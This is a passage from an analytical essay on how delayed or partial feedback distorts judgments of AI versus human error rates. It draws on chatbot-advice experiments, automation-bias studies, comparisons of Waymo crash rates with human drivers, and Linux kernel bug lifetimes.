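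A manager can also accept full responsibility for a document while believing that its author makes mistakes all the time. The paper does not report managers' estimates of how often ALEX-3 or Alex erred, and the experiment did not vary when managers learned about the errors.

### The missing experiment

The claim that fast feedback makes people misjudge AI relative to human workers is an inference from separate results. None of these experiments varied both who did the work and how long errors took to surface while keeping the true error rates equal. The medicine study, which varied the delay, had no workers. The BCG study varied the worker but not the delay. In the student and airline forecasts, people learned about the model's errors as quickly as the human's.

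A direct test could use elements of both the medicine study and the BCG study. Participants would supervise a worker through a phone app for several weeks. Half would believe the worker was an AI and half would believe it was a person, but the worker would make the same errors in both groups. Within each group, some participants would learn about each error immediately and the rest two weeks later. The researchers would ask participants to estimate the worker's error rate, both during the work and after every error had surfaced. They would ask separately what error rate participants would accept.

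The second estimate would be more revealing. If delay matters only because some errors are still hidden, it should make little difference to estimates once all the errors are known. If people discount errors they learn about late, delay should lower their estimates of both the AI's and the human's error rates. If they excuse such errors only when a human made them, delay should lower only the estimate for the human.

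Testing whether people excuse humans in particular would take a large sample. Suppose delay lowered the estimate for the human by 0.2 standard deviations more than it lowered the estimate for the AI, a small effect by psychology's usual standards. An experiment with four equal groups would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Testing whether delay lowers estimates by 0.2 standard deviations overall would take only about 800 people, roughly as many as the BCG study had.

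## Trust in chatbot advice with and without feedback

Users often don't find out when an AI is wrong, although the suspicion that fast feedback hurts AI's reputation assumes that they do. People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they may not be able to spot a mistake, and advice about a diet or a career may take years to prove right or wrong. If nobody discovers an AI's errors, its known error rate stays at zero whatever its true error rate, and people may trust it too much.

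*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on trust in chatbot advice. People learned to distrust a chatbot that was always wrong, but only if they were told the right answers.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Participants were warned that it might not always be correct.

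In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 never did. Both experiments ended with a question the participant felt unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. It ended with a question the participant had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), so the adviser was always wrong in the last conversation.

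| Experiment | Feedback | Switched to an adviser that had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsure) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (unsure) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (confident) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (confident) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, a chatbot's record did not significantly affect how often people took its advice. A chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48% of people to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The 10-point gap between that chatbot and one that had always been right could be due to chance.

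With feedback, people accepted a wrong answer from the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and from the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Both rates are for wrong answers because of how Experiment 3 chose its last question. Feedback made people less likely to accept a wrong answer from the always-wrong chatbot but more likely to accept one from the always-right chatbot. On average, they accepted the wrong answer about as often with feedback (44%) as without it (43%).

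Following the good adviser was still sensible. People in these experiments were much too sure of themselves, as 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. An adviser that had been confirmed right all four times was probably more reliable than that, and participants could not know that the researchers had made it wrong the fifth time.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. The first two experiments fit this conclusion, because feedback barely changed how often people followed the good adviser but made them follow the bad one much less. Experiment 3 fits it less well, because confirmed successes were associated with a rise from 38% to 67% in following the advice. With about 50 people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain that rise.

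Some participants in Experiment 3 got a one-line hint with the adviser's answer instead of a conversation. With feedback, they accepted 25% of the last hints from an always-right source and 6% from an always-wrong one. Without feedback, they accepted 19% and 16%. So people needed feedback to judge even a source that made no arguments. Overall, the chatbot was more persuasive in conversation (42%) than through hints (17%).

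### What people believed about the adviser's errors

After the last conversation, participants also rated how often the adviser had said something wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. With feedback (Experiment 1), the average ratings were 3.0 for the always-right adviser, 4.6 for the half-right one and 5.6 for the always-wrong one. Without feedback (Experiment 2), the corresponding ratings were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0.

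Participants without feedback had therefore noticed a problem, but could not tell an adviser that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong. In Experiment 3, ratings without feedback did not depend on the adviser's accuracy at all.

In Experiment 1, participants who received feedback rated their willingness to follow the always-wrong adviser in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% of them had just followed it on the last question, compared with about 40% expected if they had switched answers at random.

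### Why rejecting an answer did not lower trust

Participants without feedback rejected about half of the chatbot's false answers when it disagreed with them. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them in 53% of disagreements, compared with 83% for the always-right one. The figures in Experiment 3 were similar. Yet participants trusted the chatbot on the last question as much as if it had never made a mistake.

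Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough of their own answer to keep it, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A disagreement shows only that one of the two is wrong, so people have to be confident that they didn't make the mistake themselves before they can blame the adviser.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or bad (right 30% of the time), and you have a chance *c* of being right yourself. On a two-choice question, an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees with you with probability

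*c* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*) × *a*

If you are right 95% of the time, a good adviser will disagree with you 14% of the time and a bad one 68%. A single disagreement raises the chance that the adviser is bad from 50% to 83%. If you are right only 55% of the time, a good adviser will disagree with you 46% of the time and a bad one 52%, so a disagreement raises that chance from 50% to only 53%. Learning for certain that the adviser was wrong would raise it from 50% to 88%.

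The first four questions each participant saw in Experiment 2 were deliberately chosen to include two that the person had got right and two that they had got wrong. The always-right and always-wrong advisers therefore each agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so only the quality of their arguments could distinguish them. Participants said they were about 93% confident in their answers to these questions, so two disagreements should have made them suspicious, although their actual accuracy gave them little reason to be.

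That makes the experiment a hard test. An accountant who asks a chatbot about bookkeeping knows most of the answers, and would have better grounds for blaming the chatbot when they disagree. The chatbots were also set up to defend their errors, which ordinary AI systems usually aren't, and participants weren't paid for being right. But participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly and were still no harder to persuade.

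The experiments compared immediate feedback with no feedback, but did not test feedback that arrives a month later. They also had no group that talked to a human adviser and got no feedback, so they cannot show whether undiscovered errors help AI's reputation more than a person's.

### The same record from a person

Experiment 4 did include human advisers, and everyone received feedback. The researchers recruited adults online and had some of them argue for assigned answers, as the chatbots did. The 263 people who received advice were not told whether it came from a person or from GPT-5, an OpenAI model. Across all five conversations, they ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%.

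The AI may have argued better, since it wrote messages about four times as long and used mathematics far more often, so this result does not show that people prefer an adviser because it is an AI. Of the people it advised, 94% correctly guessed that it was an AI. People with a human adviser guessed no better than chance, and they were about equally likely to follow the advice whether they thought it came from a human or an AI.

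Participants also favored the AI's advice before it had any track record. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, they followed the AI 83% of the time and the human 50% of the time.

The adviser's record then mattered much more for the AI than for human advisers. On the last question, people followed an AI that had always been right 90% of the time, and one that had been right half the time 55%. They followed the equivalent human advisers 51% and 45% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance. Mistakes therefore reduced the AI's influence more than a person's, as in the student forecasts, although the half-right AI was still about as persuasive as the always-right human.

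Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. People may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, which would make its past performance a better guide to how it will do next. Or human advisers may have gained little trust from being right because they explained right answers badly. One participant's adviser, for example, claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

Participants' ratings of how often their adviser had been wrong did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers. When people learned about AI and human mistakes equally fast, they seem to have counted them about equally, though they reacted to them differently.

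### Wrong prompts and silent gauges

Researchers studied excessive trust in machines long before chatbots, especially in aviation. Automation bias there takes two forms. In a commission error, someone follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it against other evidence. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine did not signal it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half had a computer aid that announced these events. The researchers told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

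Over 100 events, the aid failed to prompt students six times when it should have and gave a wrong prompt six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, a response rate of 59%, although the report's discussion gives it as 65%. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events, a response rate of 97%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

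The aid improved students' overall performance in the experiment. Those who had it handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for those without it, because it helped on the 88 events where it worked properly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), though, presented the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its prompts were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%. They therefore overestimated its error rate about threefold, yet still relied on it too much. Automation bias is often described as too much faith in machines, but these students followed wrong prompts despite underestimating the aid. Someone who saw only their behavior would have concluded that they overestimated it.

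Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that they partly left the monitoring to the aid, regardless of how accurate they thought it was. Doing so did not improve their other work, as their joystick tracking was no more accurate.

In a follow-up with 144 students, pairs made about as many errors as people flying alone, and adding the word "Verify" to each prompt made no difference. Students taught about automation bias beforehand followed fewer wrong prompts (2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

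In a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*, pilots of computerized aircraft also made both kinds of error. When they later explained their decisions, some remembered seeing evidence that had not been there. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

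### Why people stop checking a reliable machine

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concludes that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that this happens to both experts and novices. Busy people have little reason to check a machine that is nearly always right.

A user has to check ten outputs on average to find one mistake if a machine errs on 10% of tasks, and a hundred if it errs on 1%. Each check takes the same time, so checking becomes less worthwhile as the machine improves, unless the rare mistakes are very serious.

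People can reduce their checking so much that they miss more errors from a more reliable machine. Suppose users catch every error in the outputs they check. If a machine errs on 10% of tasks and they check 95% of its outputs, they miss errors on 0.5% of tasks. If a machine errs on 1% of tasks but they check only 20% of its outputs, they miss errors on 0.8% of tasks.

People also know about fewer of the second machine's errors. Its known error rate is 0.2%, a fifth of its true rate, which makes further checking seem even less necessary. These numbers are invented, but they show how AI could come to look better than it is even if anyone who checked would easily spot every error.

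### An AI and a person with the same quiz scores

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether people would rate an AI above an equally good human if they learned about both at the same speed, a question the evidence above leaves open. In January 2023, the researchers had 203 people each answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. The researchers had chosen AI systems that were about as accurate as the human players in each subject.

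A third of the participants never learned the real scores. On average, those judging the AI thought it had scored 3.0 points higher than they had, while those judging a person thought the person had scored 0.8 points higher. The other two-thirds of participants saw the real scores after every set, and their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that.

Feedback removed most of the AI's unearned advantage in ratings, but after all 16 sets, people still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 points (5 percentage points) above an equally accurate person. For low scorers, the gap was about 0.2 points.

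This is some of the best evidence against the usual suspicion, because participants estimated accuracy directly, earned a bonus for good estimates and got equally fast feedback on the AI and the person. However, the remaining gap is small, and Kelly and colleagues do not report a separate test of whether it could be due to chance. Trivia is also a task people expect computers to excel at.

The form of the feedback may also have helped the AI. Participants saw a total, such as 8 out of 12, but not the questions the AI got wrong. They therefore couldn't notice silly answers, unlike the parents in Dreyfuss and Raux's chatbot experiment. The total also included successes, which chatbot users rarely keep track of.

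Feedback worked less well for judging particular subjects. People expected an AI's abilities in different subjects to be more closely linked than a person's. When a low-scoring AI did worse than expected overall, they lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. This made their overall estimate more accurate but their estimates for those two subjects less accurate.

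### Correcting a system's mistakes

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people saw 90 pictures in which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The boxes were wrong in 18 of the pictures. Everyone marked whether the AI had got each picture right. About half also had to fix the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and believed the system would learn from their corrections.

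People who fixed the errors gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less. This held whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%. The effect was small, explaining about 3.5% of the variation in estimates.

Both groups had seen the same errors and had to identify each one, so the error rate they knew of should have been about the same. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the extra time spent on errors made them more memorable. People may also have rated the system lower because it gave them more work.

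The same researchers followed up with *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). The first of its three experiments combined some of the 2020 data with new groups, 107 people in total, and fixed the system's accuracy at 80%. It tested separately the effects of correcting errors and of believing that the system was learning. The belief made no difference. People who made corrections again tended to give lower estimates of accuracy, but the difference was just short of statistical significance, and their trust did not differ significantly. The paper's introduction states both effects more strongly than its results justify.

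In the other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, the system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants edited those lists, but this did not lower their estimates of the system's accuracy. The researchers think that choosing the most relevant words felt less like correcting mistakes and more like teaching the system their own reasoning. They did not test this directly, though, and the text system, unlike the face detector, also explained its decisions.

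Beliefs changed even in the groups that made no corrections. Despite having prompt and complete evidence about every output, people thought that the face detector got worse over the three rounds and that the text classifier got better, when both stayed at 80%.

### When feedback corrects beliefs and when it distorts them

Feedback is most likely to correct beliefs when it counts successes as well as failures, comes from a source people accept, and covers the kind of task being judged. The quiz scores had the first two qualities and removed most of the AI's unearned lead. Feedback is more likely to distort beliefs when errors take up more of people's time than successes, or when people learn about only some of the outputs.

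Partial feedback can lead people to overestimate or underestimate an AI's error rate, even when the feedback is immediate. Suppose an AI does 100 tasks and gets 10 wrong, so its true error rate is 10%. A user checks the 20 answers that look most doubtful and finds 8 of the errors. If the user remembers that 8 of 20 checks failed, they may estimate the error rate at 40%. If they assume the 80 unchecked answers were correct, they will estimate it at 8%.

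If the user had checked 20 answers at random, they would have found two errors on average, which gives the correct rate of 10%. A sample that small is still unreliable, because it has about a 10% chance of containing no errors. To compare the AI with a colleague, the user would also have to check a random sample of the colleague's work, including work that nobody has complained about.

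## Counting crashes by driverless cars and human drivers

A fair comparison of driverless cars with human drivers would count every crash on both sides. US companies have to report most of their driverless cars' crashes within days or weeks. For human drivers, researchers rely mainly on police records, which miss about half of all crashes. Crash data therefore offer a real-world test of how much uncounted human errors can distort a comparison.

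### A car that looks worse and is safer

Suppose a city council has to decide whether to let robotaxis replace human drivers for 10 million miles of driving a year. The robotaxi company reports every crash almost immediately, while human drivers never report 60% of theirs.

| | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Share of crashes never reported | 60% | 0% |
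| True crashes per million miles | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| True crashes in 10 million miles | 50 | 30 |

The true rates come from a simple formula:

true rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − share unreported)

The driverless cars crash 40% less often than human drivers, although the reports make it look as if they crash 50% more often. A council that turned the cars away would have 20 more crashes a year.

The comparison depends heavily on the share of crashes that human drivers don't report. If they failed to report a third of their crashes, the true rates for human drivers and driverless cars would be equal. If they failed to report 30%, the human rate would be about 2.9, slightly lower than the rate for driverless cars.

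### What companies have to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports from companies since 2021. Its current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and applies to named manufacturers and operators. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver assistance that both steers and controls speed but needs constant human supervision. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

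The deadline depends on the severity of the crash:

- Companies have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a tow-away also counts.
- For automated driving systems only, companies have until the 15th of the next month to report other crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. They must also report cheaper ones if their car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

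The reporting deadline is counted from when a company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day. Ordinary drivers often have a reason not to report a crash. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization, says some keep quiet to avoid higher insurance premiums.

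Before June 2025, the order covered any contact that caused any damage. Raw reports per mile could therefore have fallen in mid-2025 even if driving did not improve.

Companies don't always report crashes fully either. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise later agreed to a consent order with NHTSA over its incomplete reports of the crash.

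### The human crashes that police never record

Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimated how many crashes are missing from US police records:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Share missing from police records |
|---|---|
| Property damage only | 59.7% |
| Injury | 31.9% |
| Death | 0% |
| All crashes | 53.2% |

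Police records omit about 34% of people with minor injuries, 6% of those with serious injuries and none of those with critical injuries. Unrecorded crashes should therefore distort a comparison of crashes that only dent bumpers much more than a comparison of crashes that cause serious injuries.

Some crashes are missing from police reports because drivers never called the police, and others because the police never filed a report. Many states require a report only when damage exceeds a threshold, which ranges from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. Blincoe and colleagues cite a survey in which drivers reported the damage to an insurer but not the police for 20% of damaged vehicles whose occupants were unhurt, and to neither for 15%.

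These estimates are uncertain. In telephone surveys for NHTSA, the unreported share of crashes was 47% in 1981 and about 30% in 2010. Part of the difference is that a driver may remember reporting a crash for which the police never filed a report. Blincoe and colleagues based their higher estimate on insurance claims because these showed more damaged vehicles than the surveys did. In the council's case, the cars are worse than people if 30% of crashes go unreported, but better if 60% do.

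### A real fleet, before and after correction

In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) faced the council's problem with real data. They studied robotaxis run by Waymo, the former Google self-driving project, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

After the researchers removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and other irrelevant reports, 372 driverless crashes remained, or about 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so on these figures Waymo's crash rate appears 83% higher.

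The researchers then read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 crashes as definite or possible cases, or 1.28 per million miles. With this count, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate.

Another way to correct the comparison is to keep Waymo's figure and add the missing human crashes. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that police records omit 55.4% of crashed vehicles. Adding them would raise the human rate to about 9.1, and Waymo's rate would be 18% lower than that. This probably understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo's reports included contacts so slight that many drivers would not consider them crashes.

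The 68% depends on judgments about short descriptions, many of them partly redacted. Teoh and colleagues call their method conservative, partly because the police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they judged reportable. But the police were also involved in 16% of the much larger group they judged not reportable. By these percentages, the police were involved in about 180 crashes across all companies, more than the 159 the researchers judged definitely or possibly reportable. Still, for Waymo's rate to match the human rate, about 203 of its 372 crashes would have to be reportable, over three times as many as the researchers counted.

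The companies also write the descriptions themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had an AI model extract facts from these texts and compared its answers with other fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this from the text in only seven. The model also classified 240 of 512 crashes as not reportable, nearly always because the description did not mention the police, even though the company had named a police agency elsewhere in the report.

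Even with perfect records for both driverless cars and human drivers, confusing crashes with crashed vehicles could make the driverless cars look worse. In 2022, about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make the fleet look about 1.8 times worse than it should.

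### Waymo's latest figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

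Waymo corrects only the benchmark for all injuries, assuming police records miss 32% of human injury crashes. Without the correction, that benchmark would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Correcting the other two benchmarks could only increase Waymo's advantage, but probably not by much for serious injuries, since police records miss few of them.

The advantage varies greatly by type of crash. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo gives these counts:

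| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and in most of them the other driver probably hit the Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

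### Which people, on which roads?

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven few or no miles without a driver, so we can't use them to compare the cars with people there. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although the limit was unknown for about a quarter of the human crashes. The researchers could not correct for this difference in streets because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit.

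Waymo adjusts for location by giving more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, its human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate for the San Francisco urban area at 1.27. Their area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, and the two analyses cover different years.

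Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than the company's benchmark, but it would be only about 47% lower than the IIHS figure. Removing the correction for unreported crashes would reduce the 90% only to about 85%, so the choice of roads matters more in this city than unreported crashes do. Waymo's choice of roads is probably closer to a fair match because dense areas usually have more crashes per mile, but it depends on a statistical adjustment by the company being evaluated. Waymo publishes the data that other researchers need to repeat the adjustment.

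Another objection is that robotaxis are well-maintained recent models, while the human average includes old cars. In response, Waymo cites a study that the insurer Swiss Re conducted with it, covering 25.3 million miles. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Compared with all human-driven cars, the reductions were only slightly larger, at 88% and 92%, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

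The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. A commenter on the LessWrong post by alyssavance argued that the proper standard is a rested, attentive driver. Another replied that the standard depends on whom the robotaxi replaces, such as a sober taxi driver or a drunk person who would otherwise have driven home. Waymo says that public data on ride-hailing drivers do not cover enough kinds of crashes for a full comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made a narrower comparison between early driverless cars and Uber drivers in San Francisco, using data from California's regulator.

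Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can get hurt in them. Jang looked at crashes with a substantial injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 66% of the crashes by human drivers and 28% of those by driverless cars. Excluding empty cars raises the driverless figure to 44%, so they account for about 42% of the gap. Companies also tow driverless cars that can't resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight, which adds mild crashes to the driverless group.

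Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car. Its airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of Waymo's advantage.

None of this evidence shows that driverless cars in general are safer than human drivers. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage for such a comparison, and a company with a poor record would have less reason to release its figures.

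### Too few deaths to compare

People care most about fatal crashes, but they are rare. *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (NHTSA, 2025) reports 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads in 2023.

In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would have about a 6% chance of being in two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance, so even a count that low would not quite meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

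Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to report deaths separately, so it includes them with serious injuries. It also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a simulation can only test the situations its designers put into it.

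### Belief and the accepted crash rate

Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), welcomed the IIHS study. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, he said that people had expected driverless cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands. This complaint is about the error rate people accept. In another part of his statement, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he complained that people overreact to a single viral video or isolated incident, which concerns what they believe the error rate to be.

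Recent survey evidence does not show which of these matters more. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes a January 2026 survey in which 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents involving their self-driving cars. People who think the cars are dangerous could give that answer, but so could people who think they are safe and want to keep checking. To measure belief, researchers would have to ask people how many crashes they expect from driverless cars and from human drivers over the same distance.

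Public reactions are also hard to interpret. Vivid events are easy to remember, and Teoh and colleagues say that two infamous crashes, Cruise's and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down whole programs. But eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes protests in San Francisco after Waymo cars killed animals. Waymo's injury figures count only people, so the protesters may have objected to a harm that the comparison leaves out, without misjudging the risk to humans.

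Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people directly, in different groups, whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving or human-driven vehicles. They concluded that people would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. The Copenhagen radiology staff polled by Lenskjold and colleagues were less demanding, accepting about three fifths as many errors from AI as from human readers.

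Whether Waymo meets the standard of Liu and colleagues depends on how researchers count human crashes. Waymo meets it using the company's corrected injury figures, which put it at about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers. It falls short without the correction, at about 3.8 times as safe, and also using the IIHS figures for all reportable crashes, at about 3.2 times. This comparison is rough because the survey asked about traffic risk in general.

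Hidden human errors can also make an accepted rate stricter than intended. If the council in the example required cars to be four times as safe as people, the limit would be 0.5 crashes per million miles based on the reported human rate and 1.25 based on the true rate. A car with one crash per million miles would exceed the 0.5 limit even though it was five times as safe as people.

### When one fault repeats across a fleet

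A stricter standard for machines is sometimes reasonable, particularly when many of them share the same software. Suppose 1,000 human drivers and 1,000 driverless cars each pass a difficult junction once a day. Each human has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing there each day, independently of the others. The cars almost never crash, but a shared fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of making all of them crash.

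Both groups average one crash a day. Over 100 days, the humans will have about 100 crashes, while the cars have a 90% chance of having none. Anyone judging by the record would then conclude that the cars were perfect. Instant reporting would not correct this belief, because there would be nothing to report until the day a thousand cars crashed. That many crashes in one day could also overwhelm a city's hospitals, which one crash a day would not.

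Real faults are rarely this extreme, but they still make a fleet's mileage less informative than the same mileage spread over thousands of unrelated drivers. Most of Waymo's comparisons also combine miles from many software versions, so a new version could contain a fault that none of those miles revealed. Waymo says that it tests each version before release, and that splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for firm conclusions.

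Shared software also has an advantage, because one repair can fix every car, while what a human driver learns from a crash reaches almost nobody else. NHTSA's reporting order exists mainly to find defects that call for a recall. The faster companies report and fix faults, the less extra safety people need to demand in advance.

Passengers may also want a robotaxi to be safer than the human average because that average includes drunk drivers. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that alcohol caused about a third of US road deaths in 2019. A robotaxi that only matched the average would therefore be less safe for many sober drivers than driving themselves, even if it would be much safer than a drunk driver. A passenger who rejects it for that reason may have judged its crash rate correctly.

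A stricter standard can lead to more crashes, though. If the council in the example insisted on cars four times as safe as people, it would reject the ones with 3.0 crashes per million miles, and there would be 20 more crashes a year. If it was mainly worried about a shared fault, it could instead require the company to try each new software version on a few cars first. In the junction example, a fault in a version running on 50 cars would cause 50 crashes instead of 1,000.

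## Software bugs found at once and bugs found after release

A software bug can go unnoticed for years, whereas drivers know at once that they have crashed, even if they never report it.

Suppose a company gives half of its programming work to AI agents and half to human developers. All of them submit their code through the same steps, and different errors come to light at each one:

- Within seconds or minutes, automatic tests fail if the code doesn't run or gives a wrong result in a case that someone thought to test.
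- Within hours or days, a reviewer objects to code that runs but is insecure, slow or hard to follow.
- After release, sometimes years later, users run into the errors that got past both.

A test fails equally fast whoever wrote the code, so feedback on AI in this company isn't inherently faster. But a developer who breaks a test will usually fix the code before anyone else hears of it, while someone supervising an agent may watch every failed attempt. The agent's known errors would then include many that a person would have corrected in private.

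### How long bugs stay hidden

Pebblebed's *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* traced 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. When kernel developers fix a bug, they often name the change that caused it, and the dates of the change and the fix show how long the bug lasted. Bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years. Developers fixed 57% within a year, but 13.5% lasted more than five. Race conditions, which cause errors only when events happen in a certain order, lasted 5.1 years on average. One memory leak lasted 19 years, and triggering it took about 20 minutes of running a particular test in a loop.

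Some of that time passed after someone had noticed the bug. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of how developers find and fix kernel bugs, the median time from the first observed crash to the fix was 35 days and the average was 138. Both are far less than two years, so the average bug probably went unnoticed for most of its life.

Pebblebed also reports that developers are finding bugs faster. They found none of the bugs introduced in 2010 within a year, but 69% of those introduced in 2022. This trend is less certain than it looks, because the percentages only include bugs that have already been fixed. Any bug introduced in 2022 but found and fixed in 2030 will lower the 69%. The 2010 figure probably reflects poor records, since developers didn't routinely record which change caused a bug until a few years later.

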